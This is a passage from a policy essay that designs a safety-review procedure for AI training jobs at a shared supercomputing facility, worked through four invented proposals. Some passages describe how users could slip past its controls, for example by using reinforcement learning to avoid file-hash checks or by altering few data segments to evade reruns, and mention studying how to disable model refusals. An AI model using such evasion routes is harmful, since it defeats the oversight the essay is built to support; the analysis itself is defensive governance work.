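- trains an agent that can act on other computers;
- would let anyone outside the facility download the weights;
- could make the compute cap harder to enforce.

The last rule comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would ban research that endangers verification of the agreement, such as a better way to split one training run among many small sites. Few computing centres seem to publish such content rules. EuroHPC JU (2021) limited commercial use of its machines to civilian applications, but a protein model for vaccines would meet that limit.

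The declaration needs more than one signature. PetaSC's *Discoverer Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* has spaces for the project leader, the operator and the individual user to sign. It also applies the same rules to everyone who uses a supercomputer in Sofia, whether they come through a national call, a EuroHPC allocation or a commercial contract. A shared facility should do both, because otherwise a user might claim not to have known the conditions, or a paying customer might negotiate looser terms.

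*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt that operators could rely on sensors instead of paperwork to identify dangerous jobs. Power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Software that classifies jobs by their computing patterns works well when users cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it on users who disguise their work.

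In Stage 6, the operator instead computes a hash of every declared file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, and checks each file against its hash before a job can read it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes something similar for data centres that the inspector does not run. The inspector hashes and timestamps all traffic in and out, and the owner must later show that the declared workloads match it. The method does not determine which workloads a regulator should allow, so it could support a committee's decisions but not replace them.

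### How two reviewers can miss a third opinion

The specialist stage needed the most correction, because experienced reviewers disagree a great deal. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) had 18 experienced dual-use reviewers each assess up to four real student projects. On two of the projects, the reviewers' ratings covered four of the five points on the risk scale. Two of the eight reviewers who assessed one project wanted to stop it.

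If a quarter of all experts share that view, a random panel of five has a 24% chance of including nobody who holds it, and a panel of two has a 56% chance. The study may overstate the disagreement, since the reviewers could not question the applicants or discuss the cases with each other. It may also do so because the researchers chose borderline projects, but those are the ones that would reach the specialists.

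The procedure pairs a specialist in the applicant's field with a security specialist because they are less likely to share a blind spot. Each may question the applicant, but writes down a risk rating from 1 to 5 before seeing the other's, so that the more senior reviewer doesn't influence the other's rating. Each must also describe a specific harm and how it would happen. If either reviewer gives a 4 or 5, the project goes to the board.

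Sending every disagreement to the board would overload it. Greene and colleagues also asked experts which of eight precautions, such as more training or better security, each project needed. Two randomly chosen experts agreed on only about five of the eight. They agreed more often about whether to modify or stop a project (81% of the time) than about milder measures (53%).

When the specialists disagree only about precautions that are easy to follow, the project gets both lists. This makes the conditions stricter than either specialist would choose. The experts in the study recommended an average of 2.4 precautions each, and given their rate of agreement, a pair's combined list would have about four. The added strictness is reasonable for a precaution like extra logging, but not for one that would ruin the project, so burdensome conditions go to the board.

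### Four proposals and their outcomes

The four proposals and the times are invented. Reviewer time includes time spent by the specialists and the board, but not by the staff who run the machines.

| Proposal | Decision | Reviewer time | Wait for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate model | Approved | 20 minutes, by the safety officer | 2 working days |
| Interpretability study | Approved with conditions | 6 hours | 8 working days |
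| Protein model | Approved in steps | 48 hours | 30 working days |
| Cyber-defence agent | Approved, then narrowed after a pause | 22 hours | 10 working days, and 5 more for the change |

### A climate model with nothing to flag

A university team wants to train a neural network on public weather records to forecast regional rainfall, and asks for 20,000 GPU-hours. None of the rules applies, so the project goes to the safety officer for a quick check.

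The officer mainly checks whether the request is plausible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a major AI company that claims to use $1 billion of computing for weather simulations, which could be suspicious. This team's request would cost about $40,000 at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. Its members have published climate research, and the weather records are about the right size for the model.

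The officer approves the project with only the standard conditions, which limit the team to the declared files and computing time. If the climate project were a cover story, the team would have to load other data to train anything else, and the file check would block that data.

### An interpretability study of an open-weight model

A small laboratory proposes an interpretability project, which studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. The researchers want to find out which internal features lead an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) to refuse dangerous requests. They ask for only 5,000 GPU-hours, but the software flags the project because they will alter a capable general-purpose model.

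The specialists see two risks. The findings could show people how to switch off a model's refusals, and a better understanding of the model might lead to more efficient training, which would weaken the cap. They consider neither serious enough for a referral. Anyone can already download this model and tamper with its refusals, so stopping the study would prevent little harm, and the results could help developers build safeguards that are harder to remove. The study involves no large training run, so a breakthrough in efficiency seems unlikely. They rate the risk 2 and 1.

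Their conditions are light. The altered copies must stay on isolated machines, and the operator deletes them at the end. If the laboratory finds a way to disable refusals that also works on models whose weights are not public, it must tell the committee before publishing. The committee can then ask it to warn those models' developers first, and the facility's agreement with the laboratory allows a delay of up to 90 days.

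### A protein model that divides the reviewers

A vaccine institute wants to train a model on several million protein sequences, some of them from viruses that infect people. The model would propose parts of new vaccines. The institute also wants to publish the weights.

The US policy of July 2026 would not prohibit this project in itself, because the project is purely computational, but its tools may still deserve a close look. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 advanced biological AI tools for their potential for misuse and marked 13 "Red", meaning high concern, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

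The first specialist designs vaccines and rates the risk 2. She writes that similar models are already public and that someone who misused this one would still need a laboratory and a lot of skill. Without the viral data, the model would be much worse at its intended job. The second works in biosecurity and rates the risk 4. He worries that a model that knows which parts of a virus the immune system recognizes could also help someone alter them, and that nobody could recall the weights. He wants the institute to leave out the viral data.

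Both positions are reasonable, and more discussion might not resolve the disagreement. Because one rating is 4, the project goes to the board. The written explanations help the board see that the specialists disagree on a question of fact (whether this model would be any better than existing tools at the task that worries the second specialist) and a question of values (how much added risk a better vaccine tool is worth).

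The board turns the first question into a test. The institute trains the model on the other data first and saves a checkpoint, then adds the viral data. Facility staff compare both versions with the public tools. Before anyone sees the scores, the board decides what result would halt the project, so that the institute cannot argue for a more generous limit. The second specialist helps to design the test, since he knows best what would change his mind.

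The board votes on the question of values and approves the project five to two, with conditions. The weights must stay at the facility, where vaccine researchers send their requests to the model and the operator keeps a record of them. Publishing the weights would need a separate decision. The majority argues that these conditions make a mistake reversible, while a refusal would stop the institute's project because of a guess. The two dissenters think the test could miss something. Their concern is reasonable, because *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the science of model evaluation as still in its early stages. Keeping the weights at the facility protects the public even if the test is poor, so the board requires both the test and the restriction on the weights.

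Greene and colleagues also argue that people don't need to agree on how large a risk is if it is easy to manage. If the institute could not do its work without the weights, however, the condition would be a heavy burden, and the board would find it harder to avoid the argument about values.

The specialists spend 16 hours on the proposal, and the seven board members spend four hours each, for a board total of 28 hours. The specialists spend another four hours reading the test results.

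### A cyber-defence agent whose owner changes the data

A software company wants to train an agent to find and repair flaws in the company's own programs, using a simulated network inside the facility. The screening software flags the project because the agent can act on computers, and the specialists spend 12 hours reviewing it, much of that on containment.

Both rate the risk 3 and approve the project. After the Hugging Face incident, they want safeguards as well as a sensible purpose. The agent may not connect to anything outside the simulation, the passwords for the logging system stay on separate machines, and any attempt to reach the internet pauses the run.

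Halfway through, the company replaces part of the training data with records of real break-ins without telling the committee. The new files do not match the declared hashes, so the software pauses the job before it reads them and alerts the safety officer.

The company says it wants the agent to recognize attackers, which may well be true. But an agent that can act on computers might also learn from the same records how to break in, whatever the company intends. The hash would not reveal this risk either, because it shows only that a file has changed, not whether the change is dangerous.

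The specialists review the new plan for ten hours and propose a narrower one. The repair agent would resume from its last checkpoint with the original data. The company would train a second, smaller model on the break-in records, which could label suspicious activity but not run commands. The company accepts, and the board never sees the case. Similarly, biology researchers could change a project before it went to the federal panel on enhanced pathogens. The yearly report should count such cases, or the procedure will look more lenient than it is.

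The company also gets a written warning. Under the U.S. government's 2026 policy, a researcher must likewise update the funding agency if a project's aims or key people change. CEA's *TGCC User Policy* (2025), which governs a large French computing centre, lets the centre ban any user who breaks its rules. A ban for a first mistake would be harsh and might lead other users to hide their changes better, but a second undeclared change would justify one.

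A more careful company could have avoided the file check by using reinforcement learning, where an agent produces much of its own training data as it practises, so the operator cannot hash that data beforehand. The operator could read samples during the run but would probably miss a small change.

### Is the procedure too slow?

A developer used to starting jobs in minutes would find a six-week wait hard to accept, but existing allocators are often no faster for research projects. EuroHPC JU (2026) says its peer review takes one month for scientific AI projects and six months for the largest projects of any kind. If the safety review runs at the same time as the scientific one, most flagged research projects lose no time, and one that goes to the board loses about two weeks. Once the committee approves a project, the team can start as many jobs as it likes within the agreed terms.

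Companies would lose more from a review. A start-up that can now get 50,000 GPU-hours in four working days might wait ten if its project is flagged. That delay seems reasonable for a project on the list, as long as the list is short. If cautious staff keep adding rules, more harmless projects will have to wait for review, so the operator should drop any rule that has produced hundreds of flags without changing any project.

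The procedure doesn't handle emergencies well. A hospital network under attack may need a new defensive tool the same day. The safety officer could allow a 72-hour run on isolated machines and send the case to the specialists afterwards, but a tool that can't leave those machines may be of little use to the hospital. Releasing it before review is what the procedure is meant to prevent.

### What if the declaration is false?

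The procedure deals fairly well with false statements about data, starting models and computing time, because the operator can check them. A customer's identity is harder to check, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes bank-style checks on the customer's real owners, key staff and stated purpose.

If member states don't trust the operator's records, the facility could rerun part of a job to check them. Scher and Thiergart discuss partial reruns as a way to check a registry of computing jobs, but they say this would need a data centre that all sides trust, which they call "a tall order". A facility that the member states run together would at least start closer to having that trust.

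Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments and the user secretly changed the data in 50 of them. Rerunning 60 random segments would take 6% of the original computation and have about a 96% chance of including at least one changed segment. If the user had changed only five, the chance would fall to about 27%. Reruns are therefore poor at exposing small deceptions, which matters because a small amount of data may be enough to teach a model something dangerous.

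The procedure would mostly fail to detect false statements about purpose. An applicant who declares the right files, stays within the limit and lies only about what the model is for would pass every automatic check. The best protection is to judge what the finished model could do in anyone's hands, as the second specialist did with the protein model, and to keep the weights inside the facility if those capabilities are worrying. The applicant's colleagues may also know the truth. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, so the facility should accept confidential reports and protect the people who make them.

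### Who would lobby the board?

Applicants, and the states behind them, would have strong reason to pressure reviewers who can refuse them computing time. The specialist stage is fairly resistant to this. If the operator draws one reviewer at random from each of two groups, an applicant who has won over a tenth of each group has a 1% chance of getting two friendly reviewers. Winning over half of each group raises that chance to 25%.

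But the same arithmetic also helps anyone who wants to obstruct a rival. A single high rating sends a project to the board, so someone with influence over a tenth of the reviewers has a 19% chance of delaying a competitor by a month. Having to explain a specific harm in writing makes this harder, because the board can see when a reviewer has little to say. The operator should also track reviewers whose referrals the board nearly always clears.

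The board is more exposed to pressure because its seven members would be publicly known. Recusal, published reasons and a public register of meetings with applicants would make improper pressure easier to notice. They would not stop a state that pays for a large share of the machines from threatening to withdraw its money. The founding agreement could require states to pay several years in advance, but a state willing to leave altogether could still get its way.

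Lobbyists may also target whoever writes the sorting rules instead of the board. A small change in wording could let a whole class of projects pass the software without a reviewer's approval. Before adopting a new rule, the operator could run the past year's proposals through the old and new versions and publish how many would no longer be flagged.
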